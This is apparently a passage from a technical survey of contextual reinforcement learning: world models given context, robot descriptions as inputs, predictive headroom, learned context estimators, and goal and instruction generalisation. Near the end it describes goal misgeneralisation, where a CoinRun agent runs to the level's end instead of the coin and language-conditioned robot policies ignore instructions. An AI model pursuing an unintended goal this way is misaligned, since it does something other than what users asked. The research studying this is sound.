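Some algorithms learn to predict the environment as well as to act in it. Dreamer is one of these:

1. An encoder combines the current observation with a memory of earlier steps to form a compact summary, the latent state.
2. A dynamics network learns to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. Together with networks that predict observations and rewards, it forms a world model.
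3. The policy trains on sequences that the world model generates, which researchers call dreams.

Concatenating the context with the observation is awkward here because only the encoder receives the observation. There are no new observations during a dream, so the policy can get the context only from the latent state, which has to retain it from the last real observation.

Prasanna and colleagues instead give the context c directly to most parts of the system. The dynamics network computes

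h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, c)

where h is the predictable part of the latent state, z is the random part and a is the action. The networks that reconstruct the observation and predict the reward also receive c, and so do the policy and its value function.

They compared this contextual Dreamer with versions that received no context or concatenated context, over ten runs. The table gives scores for settings outside the training range, with 0 for random behaviour and 1 for expert performance. "Measurements" means the agent received quantities such as positions and speeds instead of camera images.

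| Task and varied setting | Observation | No context | Concatenation | Contextual Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, pole length | Measurements | 0.996 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| Cartpole, pole length | Camera | 0.169 | 0.210 | 0.374 |
| Cartpole, pole length and gravity | Camera | 0.149 | 0.257 | 0.334 |
| Walker, motor strength | Measurements | 0.571 | 0.597 | 0.674 |
| Walker, motor strength and gravity | Measurements | 0.764 | 0.727 | 0.677 |
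| Walker, motor strength and gravity | Camera | 0.666 | 0.724 | 0.691 |

When ordinary Dreamer received measurements but not the pole's length, it balanced poles of unseen lengths almost as well as the experts did. This supports the suspicion that a training problem caused at least part of the 40% difference in finished cartpole episodes, although Dreamer's memory may also have helped it infer the length.

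The camera results are more surprising, because the image already shows how long the pole is. Giving the contextual version the length as a number still more than doubled its score on unseen lengths, to 0.374, though this was far below expert performance. The number may help because a network can misinterpret images of poles longer or shorter than any it has seen.

The contextual version had the best scores overall, but not in every comparison. When gravity and motor strength both varied in Walker and the agent received measurements, ordinary Dreamer did better outside the training range than either version with context. Inside the range, the contextual version was slightly ahead, at 0.982 against 0.966. Learning to rely on an input can therefore make an agent worse outside the training range even when it helps inside it.

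Prasanna and colleagues also examined the images that the world models produced for unfamiliar pole lengths. The version with concatenated context produced only poles within the range of lengths seen in training. For the shorter unfamiliar length, the contextual version produced a blurred, shorter pole, and for the longer one it added pixels to the top of the longest familiar pole. When they changed the context value but kept the original observation, the contextual version's images matched the new value more closely than the other version's did. This suggests that the contextual version had partly separated the pole's length from its position, but the evidence is only a few example images.

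### Inputs that remain valid in a new place

A world model can also fail in a new context even when the dynamics haven't changed. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, tested this in a grid with four rooms, where moving forward always takes the agent one cell ahead unless something blocks it. They trained two algorithms that learn world models, Dyna-Q and TD-MPC, in one room and then, without further training, measured how well each model predicted the result of a single action in the other rooms.

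The agent's observation took one of three forms:

- its direction and its coordinates on the whole map;
- its direction and the distance to the nearest obstacle in front, behind and on each side;
- all of these together.

Prediction errors rose in the new rooms when the models received map coordinates, especially when both coordinates were outside the training range. Errors were much more stable when the models received distances, and fell in between when they received both. Adding distances therefore didn't stop the models from relying on coordinates, which made their predictions worse in new rooms.

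The rooms also had different layouts, so Mesbah and Wu repeated the test in an exact copy of the training room, 26 or 39 cells away. Errors still rose when the agent was given map coordinates, even though the rules were also identical. A new layout in the original place is a different problem, because coordinates alone don't show where the new walls are.

These models received no context input. A network given the room's offset as context could in principle subtract it from the coordinates and recover the familiar ones, but a network trained in a single room would have no examples from which to learn the subtraction. The distance observation makes the subtraction unnecessary. Mesbah and Wu call it an optimistic reference because they designed it to be unaffected by changes of location, whereas real observations usually mix stable and unstable information. Their experiment also measured prediction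 errors, not the rewards an agent would collect.

### A robot description that is known at deployment

Some facts that affect the dynamics are easy to obtain for a real machine. A standard description file for a robot arm lists how its joints connect and how far apart they are. Chen, Murali and Gupta (2018) gave the policy this geometry as input in *Hardware Conditioned Policies for Multi-Robot Transfer Learning*. Three numbers give each joint's position relative to the previous joint, and three more give its orientation. Including the connections to the base and the gripper, a seven-joint arm needs 48 numbers. Arms with fewer joints have zeros in the unused entries.

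They created nine types of simulated arm by removing and rearranging the joints of a Sawyer robot, and trained on eight types at a time. Each type had 140 versions with different link lengths and dynamics. The policies set the motors' torques directly, so the same command could move two arms in very different ways. The table shows success rates on 1,000 arms of the type left out of training.

| Task | Left-out type | With description (%) | Without (%) |
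|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a random target | E (6 joints) | 88.0 | 2.7 |
| Reach a random target | H (6 joints) | 92.5 | 0.2 |
| Insert a peg, fixed hole | E (6 joints) | 87.6 | 0.8 |
| Insert a peg, fixed hole | H (6 joints) | 92.2 | 0.0 |
| Insert a peg, fixed hole | I (7 joints) | 65.6 | 0.1 |
| Insert a peg, random hole | E (6 joints) | 76.1 | 0.0 |
| Insert a peg, random hole | H (6 joints) | 4.1 | 0.1 |
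| Insert a peg, random hole | I (7 joints) | 23.5 | 0.2 |

The policies without the description succeeded less than 8% of the time even on types they had trained on. They had not learned the tasks, so their scores provide little evidence about generalisation to new types. The policies with the description provide better evidence. In the reaching task that left out type H, the policy with the description succeeded on 93% to 98% of new arms of the familiar types and on 92.5% of type H arms.

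Generalisation was much worse for random holes. Some arms could not physically reach some holes, but this cannot explain the 4.1% success rate on type H, because policies trained with type H included succeeded on it 60% to 66% of the time. A full description of an unfamiliar arm was not enough for this harder task, although the policy usually brought the peg close to the hole.

One of the policies also ran on a physical Sawyer arm, which has seven joints, like one of the types of arm used in training. It reached 75% of 20 random targets, though its movements were jerky. The policy without the description did not come close.

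The description covers geometry but leaves out friction, damping and mass, which are hard to measure on a real arm. Chen, Murali and Gupta tested whether including those values would help. They trained policies on seven-joint arms that differed only in their dynamics. A policy given no dynamics values succeeded almost every time at reaching and at inserting a peg into a fixed hole. Adding the true values slowed learning, and so did adding the same number of random values. In another test, a policy trained with damping below 2 still succeeded every time at values up to 30. Its success rate fell to 85% between 30 and 40 and to 47% between 40 and 50, where the motors were probably too weak to move some joints.

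The dynamics mattered more for a simulated one-legged hopping robot, where a policy given the true geometry and dynamics earned more reward than one given only the geometry. Chen, Murali and Gupta also gave each of 1,000 training hoppers its own list of 32 numbers, which the training algorithm adjusted along with the policy. This worked about as well as supplying the true values. But a new hopper has no such list until someone trains the system on it, so the method lacks the geometric description's main advantage of being available before the robot moves.

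### Measuring what the context could add

The arms did well without knowing their own friction and mass, while the hopper benefited from similar information. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, propose a way to measure how much such information could add to predictions. Predictive headroom is the information that the context adds about the next state, beyond what the current state and action already provide. In symbols, it is the conditional mutual information

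I(c; s′ | s, a)

where s′ is the next state. It equals the difference in average prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, between the best possible predictor without the context and the best possible predictor with it. A headroom of zero means that the context adds nothing to the prediction.

Suppose an agent is in a corridor where a hidden wind, equally likely to blow left or right, always pushes it one cell. If the agent's position gives no information about the wind, the headroom is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the agent has drifted so far left that a leftward wind is 90% likely, the headroom falls to about 0.33, because a predictor can already make a good guess. If instead all the possible winds blow left with different strengths and the agent is against the left wall, the headroom is zero, because the wall stops the agent however strong the wind is.

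The Wind experiment combines these effects on an empty grid of 36 cells. In each episode, a hidden wind has a random direction and strength along each axis, and after every action it may push the agent one cell along either axis. The agent starts in a corner and acts at random for up to 256 steps, over 5,000 episodes. Smirnov and colleagues made three calculations:

1. They gave equal weight to every combination of cell, direction and action, and treated all winds as equally likely. Knowing the wind was worth 0.871.
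2. They weighted the combinations by how often the agent visited them, but still treated all winds as equally likely. This reduced the figure to 0.620, because the agent spent more time in places where the winds had similar effects.
3. They kept those visits and also accounted for how often each wind had brought the agent to each place. This gives the actual headroom, which was only 0.077.

Most of the information about the wind was therefore already in the agent's position. If the agent is far to the right, a rightward wind probably pushed it there. A policy without memory can use this evidence, even though it has no input for the wind.

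In the Resistance experiment, each action fails with a hidden probability between 0 and 0.9, and a failed action leaves the agent where it is. The same three calculations gave 0.062, 0.059 and 0.055. The agent's position revealed little about the failure probability, but knowing it also added little. This is because four of the grid's seven actions, such as picking up an object, do nothing on an empty grid whether they fail or not. For an action that would change the state, the gain from knowing the failure probability is about 0.15, and averaging over all the actions lowers it to 0.062.

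Wind and Resistance have similar headroom (0.077 and 0.055), although the hidden wind changes the dynamics far more than the hidden failure rate does. The range of settings in a simulator is therefore a poor predictor of how much a policy could learn from them.

In another experiment, Attractor, one of four hidden corners pulled on a moving object. The figures were 1.006, 1.006 and 0.109. The object's position and velocity accumulated evidence about the hidden force, as the agent's position did in Wind.

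### Removing the evidence from the state

If the state accumulates evidence, moving the agent to a random place during an episode should remove some of that evidence and increase the headroom. Smirnov and colleagues tested this without changing the hidden context.

| Reset | Wind | Attractor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.078 | 0.112 |
| Position only, every 10 steps | not tested | 0.143 |
| Full, every 10 steps | 0.411 | 0.473 |
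| Full, every 2 steps | 0.723 | not tested |

A full reset in Wind changed the agent's position and direction. In Attractor, it moved the object and set its velocity to zero. Resetting only the object's position had a much smaller effect, because its velocity still showed which way the hidden force had been pulling. A benchmark designer who wants to hide the context therefore has to consider every part of the state that could reveal it.

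Resets also change which places the agent visits, so they do not exactly measure the evidence in the state. Resetting every two steps in Wind raised the headroom to 0.723, above the 0.620 calculated for the places visited without resets. Unequal episode lengths may also have affected the Wind figures. An episode ends when the agent reaches a goal, so winds that keep it away contribute more steps to the data. Attractor episodes all have the same length, so this cannot explain the large drop there.

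### From prediction to performance

Smirnov and colleagues used small synthetic tasks in which they knew the exact dynamics, and all their agents acted at random. A trained policy visits different states, so its headroom could be higher or lower. They also measured one-step predictions and did not train any policies or compare returns.

Headroom does not measure whether there are conflict states, where the best action depends on the context, so a policy may not need the context even when headroom is high. A context that matters in only a few states may have low average headroom but still determine whether the agent succeeds.

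A context input can still help a particular network when headroom is low, because headroom describes the best possible predictor, and a real network may fail to use evidence in its input. For example, Dreamer's camera images showed the length of the pole, but supplying the length as a number still improved its results. Smirnov and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the information in the inputs separately from the errors of the networks that use them.

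Low headroom could explain why Pendulum policies gained nothing on average from knowing the rod's length. A successful policy spends much of each episode holding the rod nearly upright and still. In that position, gravity exerts little torque and the motor needs to apply little, so rods of different lengths behave alike. This is a guess, because Smirnov and colleagues mention CARL only as an example and did not measure headroom on its Pendulum task. Alternatively, knowing the length may have helped, but the failed training runs obscured the benefit. Measuring headroom in the states that trained policies visit would show whether the length could have improved their predictions there.

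## Simulations in which the policy must infer the dynamics

A deployed robot usually has no sensor for an object's mass or a floor's friction, but both affect how things move when the robot acts. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Preparing for the Unknown*, built a controller on this fact from two networks. The universal policy, π(s, μ), receives the state s and the dynamics parameters μ, such as mass and friction. The other network, φ, performs online system identification, which means that it estimates μ from the last few states and actions. They trained both in simulation:

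1. They drew many values of μ at random and trained the policy with the true μ as input.
2. They ran the finished policy, still with the true μ, and trained φ to predict μ from short stretches of the recorded motion.
3. They joined the two, so that at every step φ produced an estimate μ̂ and the policy took the action π(s, μ̂).

The joined system did much worse than the policy with the true μ. All the recordings in step 2 came from a policy that was given the true μ. After the networks were joined, a wrong estimate led to a wrong action, such as pushing a light box as if it were heavy. The resulting motion was unlike anything in φ's training data, so the next estimate was likely to be worse.

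Yu and colleagues fixed this by collecting new data from the joined system. The policy acted on φ's estimates of μ while the simulator used the true μ, and they trained φ to predict the true μ from the new recordings. After three to five rounds, the joined system performed almost as well as the policy given the true μ.

The four simulated tasks were balancing a double pendulum with an unknown centre of mass, throwing a block of unknown mass, hopping on a floor of unknown friction, and swinging up a pole of unknown length with an unknown weight at its tip. A history of three steps was enough in each task. The hopper was trained on friction coefficients from 0.3 to 1.0, but even when given the true coefficient, it hopped well only above about 0.6.

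Outside the training range, the swing-up policy did significantly better with φ's estimates than with the true values. Yu and colleagues trained it on poles of up to 0.8 metres and weights of up to 1 kilogram, then tested it at up to 1.4 metres and 1.9 kilograms. They suggest that φ's estimates varied over time and in effect switched the policy between behaviours it had already learned, but they did not test this. The performance of an oracle, which is given the true values, is therefore not always an upper limit in new contexts.

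### Three ways to train the estimator

A context estimator does not have to output physical quantities. It can turn the recent history H into any list of numbers z = φ(H) that helps the policy. Researchers train it with one of three losses, or a combination:

- **Parameter regression** minimises ‖φ(H) − μ‖², the squared error in the true parameters. It requires privileged information, because the simulator has to supply μ.
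- **Next-state prediction** minimises ‖f(s, a, z) − s′‖², where f is another network that predicts the next state s′ from the state, the action and z. It requires only recorded motion.
- **Policy loss** uses the same loss that trains the policy π(s, z). The algorithm calculates how a change in z would affect that loss and adjusts φ accordingly, so z comes to contain whatever helps the policy earn reward.

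*Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) combines next-state prediction with the reinforcement-learning loss. Iannotta and colleagues compare all three approaches on a robot arm.

### When different parameters produce the same motion

Parameter regression can ask for information that the history does not contain. Suppose an arm pushes a box across a table so slowly that acceleration is negligible. The force that keeps the box moving is the friction coefficient times the mass times gravity, which is the same for these two boxes:

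| Box | Mass | Friction coefficient | Force to keep it sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 kg | 0.6 | 5.9 N |
| B | 3 kg | 0.2 | 5.9 N |

The boxes respond identically to every slow push, so no estimator can tell them apart. If they are equally likely, the estimator minimizes the regression loss by outputting the averages, 2 kilograms and 0.4. A box with those values would need a push of 7.8 newtons, a third more than either real box needs. A policy that used these estimates would therefore push too hard, even though the history contained enough information to choose the right force.

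An estimator trained on next-state prediction could store only the product of mass and friction, which is 0.6 for both boxes. For a slow push, that number is enough to predict the motion exactly and is all the policy needs. The difference between the boxes matters only if the arm pushes harder. Under a force of 10 newtons, box A accelerates at 4.1 metres per second squared and box B at 1.4, so the estimator can tell them apart by their motion.

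Smirnov and colleagues cite this kind of overlap between parameters as one cause of low predictive headroom. Rapid Motor Adaptation, for legged robots, and SPARC, for racing cars, estimate a learned summary of the true parameters instead of the parameters themselves.

### Training on predictions or on reward

Next-state prediction can also make an estimator learn more than the policy needs, because it rewards accuracy about every part of the dynamics. Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024), in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a policy that will not train further should receive only the information relevant to its own behaviour. They compared their estimator, trained with the policy loss, with one trained on next-state prediction and then frozen while the policy learned.

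The comparison used four CARL tasks and ten training runs per method. A score of 0 matches random behaviour, and 1 matches a policy trained only on the task's default setting. Each cell gives the score inside the training range, then the score outside it.

| Task and varied setting | Policy loss | Next-state prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, time between actions | 1.05 / 1.09 | 1.04 / 1.01 |
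| Pendulum, rod length | 1.01 / −0.03 | 0.47 / −0.48 |
| Mountain car, engine power | 0.32 / −0.12 | 0.58 / 0.55 |
| Four-legged robot, torso mass | 1.04 / 1.06 | 0.93 / 0.95 |

The policy loss did better on three tasks, but its advantage was large only on the pendulum. On cartpole and the four-legged robot, scores were near 1, which means the policy did about as well as one trained on a single setting, so there was little to gain from inferring the context.

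The exception is the mountain car, where some engine powers were negative, which reverses the controls. The policy-loss method collected far more reward than next-state prediction during training but did worse in the test. The policy-loss method's summary may have captured what distinguished the training contexts but omitted what would have identified new ones. Besides using different losses, the two methods differ in that only one estimator kept learning alongside the policy.

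Ndir and colleagues tested how well another model could recover the true setting from z. For the four-legged robot, the mean squared error was 1,108 with the policy loss and 1,222 with next-state prediction. The test masses ranged from 1 to 100, and always guessing their average would give an error of about 990. Therefore, z contained almost no usable information about the mass, although both policies walked well. A policy that received the true mass did substantially worse than either.

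### Inferred context compared with true context

*Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Röder, Benad and colleagues, 2025) adds an estimator called DALI to Dreamer, which trains a policy inside a learned world model. DALI is a transformer that turns a window of recent observations and actions into eight numbers. It is trained to predict the next state, and the world model receives its output along with each new observation.

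The two tasks were swinging a ball on a string into a cup, with varying gravity and string length, and Walker, with varying gravity and motor strength. Every method scored between 0.92 and 0.97 inside the training range. The table gives scores outside that range, over ten runs. The two columns with true context show results for the designs that Prasanna and colleagues had compared.

| Task and observation | No context | True context, concatenated | True context, throughout the model | DALI |
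|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup, measurements | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Ball in cup, camera | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Walker, measurements | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

In Walker with camera images, concatenating the true context did slightly better than DALI (0.78 against 0.76). The DALI column shows the better of two versions for each task, which also favours the method a little. The ball-in-cup scores are low partly because the test included gravity as low as a fifth of the weakest used in training.

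To see what the eight numbers represented, Röder and colleagues changed them one at a time and had the world model predict how the ball would swing if no control were applied. Changing the number with the most recognisable effect made the string look shorter and the ball swing faster, as if gravity had also increased. The frequency of a small pendulum swing depends only on the ratio of gravity to string length, so a number that combines the two can be a useful summary, like the product of mass and friction for the boxes.

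Estimators can also help agents that must handle new rewards. A behavioural foundation model learns from recorded motion without rewards, and can then pursue a reward function supplied later. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) studies a type that does this by predicting which states each behaviour will visit. If the recordings come from mazes with different doorways, the model averages its predictions over the mazes and may choose a route that works in none of them.

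Bobrin and colleagues used next-state prediction to train a transformer to summarise the dynamics, and gave the summary to the model. In a further version, they also linked the model's behaviour codes to the summary, so that behaviours for different dynamics had separate codes. The table shows scores on familiar dynamics, then on unseen ones.

| Task and hidden setting | No context | Number of the environment | Estimator | Estimator with separate codes |
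|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point in a maze, layout | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.92 / 0.08 | 0.76 / 0.45 | 0.88 / 0.55 |
| Ant-like robot, wind direction | 390 / 250 | 780 / 50 | 680 / 550 | 740 / 640 |
| Object manipulation, friction | 0.40 / 0.20 | 0.95 / 0.00 | 0.60 / 0.45 | 0.70 / 0.55 |

A model that received each environment's ID number did best on familiar dynamics and worst on new ones. The ID is an arbitrary label, so this result does not show that a model given the true wind angle or friction would also have failed on new dynamics. The estimator's summaries of the wind formed a circle ordered by wind angle, and those for the four unseen angles fell in the correct places between the others, so the model could interpolate.

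### Reversed controls and hypernetworks

Small errors in z matter most when different contexts require opposite actions. Benad and colleagues designed a method for these cases. Like the Decision Adapter, it uses a hypernetwork to generate some of the policy's weights, but the hypernetwork receives the estimate z instead of the true context. This way, z changes the calculation that the policy performs, not just the numbers it processes, as a normal input would.

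In their design, the main network first turns the state into a list of features y. A small module then adds a correction:

ỹ = y + W_up(z) · max(0, W_down(z) · y)

The hypernetwork produces the two weight tables, W_up and W_down, from z. In the earlier motor example, the correct force was c·x, where x is a position error and c is −1 for reversed wiring. If the features are max(0, x) and max(0, −x), the module can multiply the first by c and the second by −c, then add the results to get c·x. When x is 3 and the wiring is reversed, the features are 3 and 0, and the module outputs −3, the correct force, whereas the two-unit formula for concatenated context gave 1.

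The estimator is a recurrent network that reads a window of recent steps. One hypernetwork adjusts the policy, the value function and the next-state predictor. Only the prediction loss trains the estimator and the hypernetwork, so the policy has to earn reward with adjustments learned for prediction.

The table adds the methods that infer the context to the earlier results for this benchmark. Only the benchmark's non-overlapping tasks require the policy to be given the context or to infer it.

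| Method | Source of context | Overlapping | Non-overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | None | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Decision Adapter | True values | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Amago | Recurrent memory | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Estimator, concatenated | Inferred | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Improved estimator, concatenated | Inferred | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Improved estimator, shared hypernetwork | Inferred | 0.76 | 0.80 |

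On the non-overlapping tasks, inferring the context recovered most of what domain randomisation lost, even with simple concatenation. The improved estimator, which hides some inputs at random during training and keeps its outputs in a fixed range, raised the score by 0.03, and the shared hypernetwork raised it by another 0.05. The full method slightly outscored the Decision Adapter, which received the true context values, but trained 79% more slowly than the simplest estimator.

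The best method's summaries contained less information about the true context than the simpler estimators' summaries did. In a task with a varying mass and a motor that might be reversed, they separated the two motor directions clearly but the different masses poorly. Benad and colleagues prove an upper limit on how noisy the policy's training updates can be, which falls as z varies less. Discarding details that do not affect the best action could therefore make learning steadier, although the upper limit does not prove that this caused the higher scores.

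### Separate estimators and memory

A recurrent policy does not need a separate estimator. It carries a list of numbers from one step to the next, and training for reward determines what they store. A transformer policy can instead look back at earlier steps directly. Either can in principle store anything useful, but it has to learn what is useful from reward, which is often a weak signal. Yu and colleagues chose separate networks partly because they expected supervised training of the estimator to need less data, but they did not test this against a recurrent policy.

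Amago, the recurrent agent in the table, relies on memory alone to infer the dynamics. It scored 0.73 on the non-overlapping tasks, almost the same as the 0.74 of a policy with the true context concatenated. The shared hypernetwork did better overall, especially in cartpole with a reversible motor (967 against 639). But Amago also uses a different learning algorithm and a much larger network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a separate estimator.

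DALI provides a closer comparison because ordinary Dreamer already has a recurrent memory. Adding the estimator nearly doubled the score outside the training range in the ball task with measurements as input, but raised it only from 0.75 to 0.78 in Walker. Röder and colleagues argue that Dreamer's fixed-size memory has to hold the ball's motion as well as the context, so it may lose information about gravity. Their main theorem is weaker than this argument. It guarantees that adding DALI reduces the information about the context in Dreamer's memory by at most a small amount, not that it increases this information.

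### Dynamics that change during an episode

An estimator that keeps updating can respond when the dynamics change. Yu and colleagues tested this by running their hopper along a track with a friction coefficient of 0.9, except between 20 and 30 metres, where it differed. A policy whose friction input stayed at 0.9 did worse than one that received φ's estimates. The policy did about as well with the estimates as with the true friction at each moment, and sometimes better, although neither network had trained on friction that changed.

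The three-step history probably helped because it dropped old evidence quickly. Averaging over a longer history reduces noise but makes the estimate slower to reflect a change. Suppose each step gives an independent reading of friction with a typical error of 0.2. Averaging three readings reduces the error to about 0.12, and averaging 50 reduces it to about 0.03. If friction then drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the three-step average reaches about 0.5 after three steps, while the 50-step average is still about 0.7 after 25. The estimator that Ndir and colleagues used averages over the whole episode so far, so it would respond more slowly the later the change came.

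In *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026) varied the context within training episodes, for example in waves, gradual drifts or sudden jumps, but tested the policies in fixed contexts. The context was the pole length in cartpole and the position of a load on a two-legged robot and on a racing car. The table compares the best schedule for each task with ordinary training.

| Context in training episodes | Policy receives it | Cartpole | Two-legged robot | Racing car |
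|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Yes | 429 | 31 | −86 |
| Fixed | No | 410 | 92 | 104 |
| Changing | Yes | 468 | 151 | −35 |
| Changing | No | 463 | 131 | 592 |

Changing the context during training helped in every comparison, but the best of many schedules was chosen using these same scores, so the benefit looks larger than it would be for a schedule chosen in advance. Giving the policy the context helped the two-legged robot only when the context changed during training. The racing car, which drives from camera images, failed whenever its policy received the context. These policies had learned to drive during training and then got worse, so unstable learning is a more likely cause than the context itself.

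Mráz and Biedenkapp had expected changing contexts to make agents visit more varied states, but in cartpole, agents visited between 6.5% and 6.8% of the possible states under every schedule. They conclude that the order of experiences within an episode produced the benefit. Every test context was fixed, so the experiment, unlike the hopper test, does not measure whether a policy can adapt when the context changes.

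### Acting before enough evidence arrives

Every estimator starts an episode with an empty history. Ndir and colleagues set z to zero for the first step, so the first action cannot depend on the context. Bobrin and colleagues avoid this by giving the estimator a recording of random exploration in the new environment before the task begins. Their scores do not account for this exploration, and performance was poor when the recording was shorter than a full episode of 100 steps. For typical simulated control tasks, Röder and colleagues calculate that a window of about 64 steps should contain most of the information about the context, if the agent's actions make different contexts distinguishable.

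*Scaling to Adapt* (2026) measured how a world model's predictions improve as it receives more examples from a new environment. The model trained on a grid with one special rule at a time, then predicted the results of moves under unseen pairs of rules. Its accuracy rose from 31.6% with no examples to 69.3% with 256, without further training. With an unfamiliar rule in which a gate blocks sideways movement, examples improved accuracy overall but reduced it for the moves that the gate should have stopped.

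How much an agent loses by not knowing the dynamics at first depends on what it does before it learns them. Suppose a cart is 1 metre from its target, and a command of u metres moves it towards the target if the wiring is normal and away from it if the wiring is reversed. The two wirings are equally likely, and the penalty for each step is the squared distance that remains. Staying still gives a penalty of 1. Commanding the full metre leaves the cart either at the target or 2 metres away, for an average penalty of 2. A test command of 0.1 metres gives an average penalty of 1.01 and reveals the wiring, so the next command can take the cart to the target. Such tests are not always possible. In Chen and colleagues' door example, the agent cannot undo its first choice.

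With noisy sensors, the estimator may give only a 60% probability that the wiring is normal. Commanding the full metre then gives an average squared error of 1.6, which is worse than staying still. The best command is 0.2 metres, with an average squared error of 0.96. At 90% probability, the best command is 0.8 metres, and the full metre is only slightly worse (0.40 against 0.36). The policy therefore needs both the estimate and its certainty as inputs.

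Parameter regression can express this uncertainty by accident. If normal wiring is coded as 1 and reversed wiring as −1, and normal wiring has a 60% probability, the estimate that minimises squared error is 0.2. But a universal policy trained only on the true values 1 and −1 may respond badly to 0.2. Training the policy on the estimator's outputs, including some from short histories, could solve this. Ndir and colleagues instead computed z during training from up to 20 steps drawn from all earlier episodes in the same context, so their policies had little practice at acting on the few steps available at the start of a test.

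## Tests that change the goal or the instruction after training

A policy cannot infer what the user wants from motion, so without a goal as input it pursues whatever earned reward in training. A policy that receives the goal may still ignore it, because the training data may not require using it. Either policy may competently do the wrong thing, but the causes and remedies differ.

### Goals that training leaves ambiguous

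Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent still acts competently in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Langosco and colleagues first demonstrated this in CoinRun, a Procgen platform game in which the agent has to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it after training, the agent still avoided obstacles but often ignored the coin and ran to the end. The training rewards had not distinguished between reaching the coin and reaching the end, because both were always in the same place.

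The agent could see the coin on the screen, but its training lacked evidence that the coin was what mattered. An extra input naming the coin as the goal would not have helped if that input never changed during training. The training levels would have to vary the coin's position, or vary the goal and its label together, as training for a universal value function approximator does.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies which goals agents acquire when their training fits more than one. The agents trained in small mazes containing an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Each agent saw an image of the maze but received no description of the goal. It earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 on every other step. Twelve agents trained on one object each. Copies of them then trained on a second object,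 which produced 96 more agents, and the main analysis covers all 108.

For the test, Brown and Young put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They added a new colour and two new shapes, which gave 24 objects and 276 pairs, and ran 100 episodes per pair. Training did not require an agent to choose consistently between objects, but most of its choices fitted a single ranking. Brown and Young fitted a score for each object to three quarters of an agent's pairs, and these scores predicted its preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. That figure comes from a larger set of about 298 agents, some of which had trained with a distracting object in the maze.

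Shape usually outweighed colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, although one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. These agents used convolutional image networks, in which earlier work had found a similar preference for shape, so other networks may behave differently.

Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still had strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training on a goal changes the values of its features until their total reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 1, every feature starts at 0, and all features learn equally fast:

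| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red diamond only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

After training on the red cross, a red diamond is already worth 0.5, so the second stage adds only 0.25 to the value of each of its features, red and diamond. Diamonds end up with half the value they would have had without the first stage, and crosses keep their value even though they no longer earn reward. The agents showed both effects.

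The full model lets features learn at different speeds and influence one another. It has 57 fitted parameters, shared by all the agents, and it predicted the preferred object from the training history alone in 87.71% of clear cases. A version that used only the last goal was correct in 77.28%, and a version that used both goals but not their order was correct in 87.10%. Information about earlier goals therefore improves the prediction considerably, but their order adds little. Each agent trained only once, with one algorithm and in one kind of maze. None had a goal input, so the experiment does not show whether supplying the goal in both stages would have stopped the first goal from persisting.

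### When the image predicts the instruction

Many recent robot policies receive a goal as a sentence. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs arm movements. Developers usually start with a network pretrained on images and text, then train it to imitate demonstrations. The usual simulated benchmark is LIBERO, which has four main suites of ten tasks each, with 50 human demonstrations per task. The standard test repeats the training tasks with the same instructions and only slight changes in where the objects start.

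Suppose the training data contain a wooden table and a marble table, each with a bowl and a drawer. The instructions are "pick up the bowl" and "open the drawer". Conditional entropy measures how uncertain the instruction ℓ remains after one has seen the image v:

H(ℓ | v) = −Σ p(v) Σ p(ℓ | v) ln p(ℓ | v)

| Instructions in the training data | H(ℓ \| v) | Best success when ignoring the instruction |
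|---|---|---|
| Wooden table always bowl, marble table always drawer | 0 | 100% |
| The same pairing in 99% of episodes | 0.056 | 99% |
| Both instructions equally common at both tables | 0.69 | 50% |

In the first row, a policy can imitate every demonstration from the image alone. If a user then asks it to open the drawer at the wooden table, it may pick up the bowl instead. Training does not reveal this problem because the data contains none of Benjamins and colleagues' conflict states, where one image requires two different actions. The conflict appears only when someone gives a new instruction in a familiar scene.

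Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, make the general argument with an inequality:

I(a; ℓ | v) = H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is the information the instruction adds about the action a once the image is known. It plays the same role for instructions as predictive headroom does for dynamics. If the image almost determines the instruction, a policy that ignores language can have nearly the lowest possible training loss.

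To estimate H(ℓ | v), they trained a classifier to guess the instruction from a random video frame. The estimate was 0.0000000016 for the ten tasks in LIBERO's Object suite and 0.072 for their own pick-and-place data, which had 75 instructions. Even 0.072 is surprisingly low, since each scene offered four objects to pick up and the first frame cannot show which one the instruction will name. Later frames show it because the arm is already moving towards the object or holding it. The classifier may also have memorised some training scenes.

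### The 2025 tests

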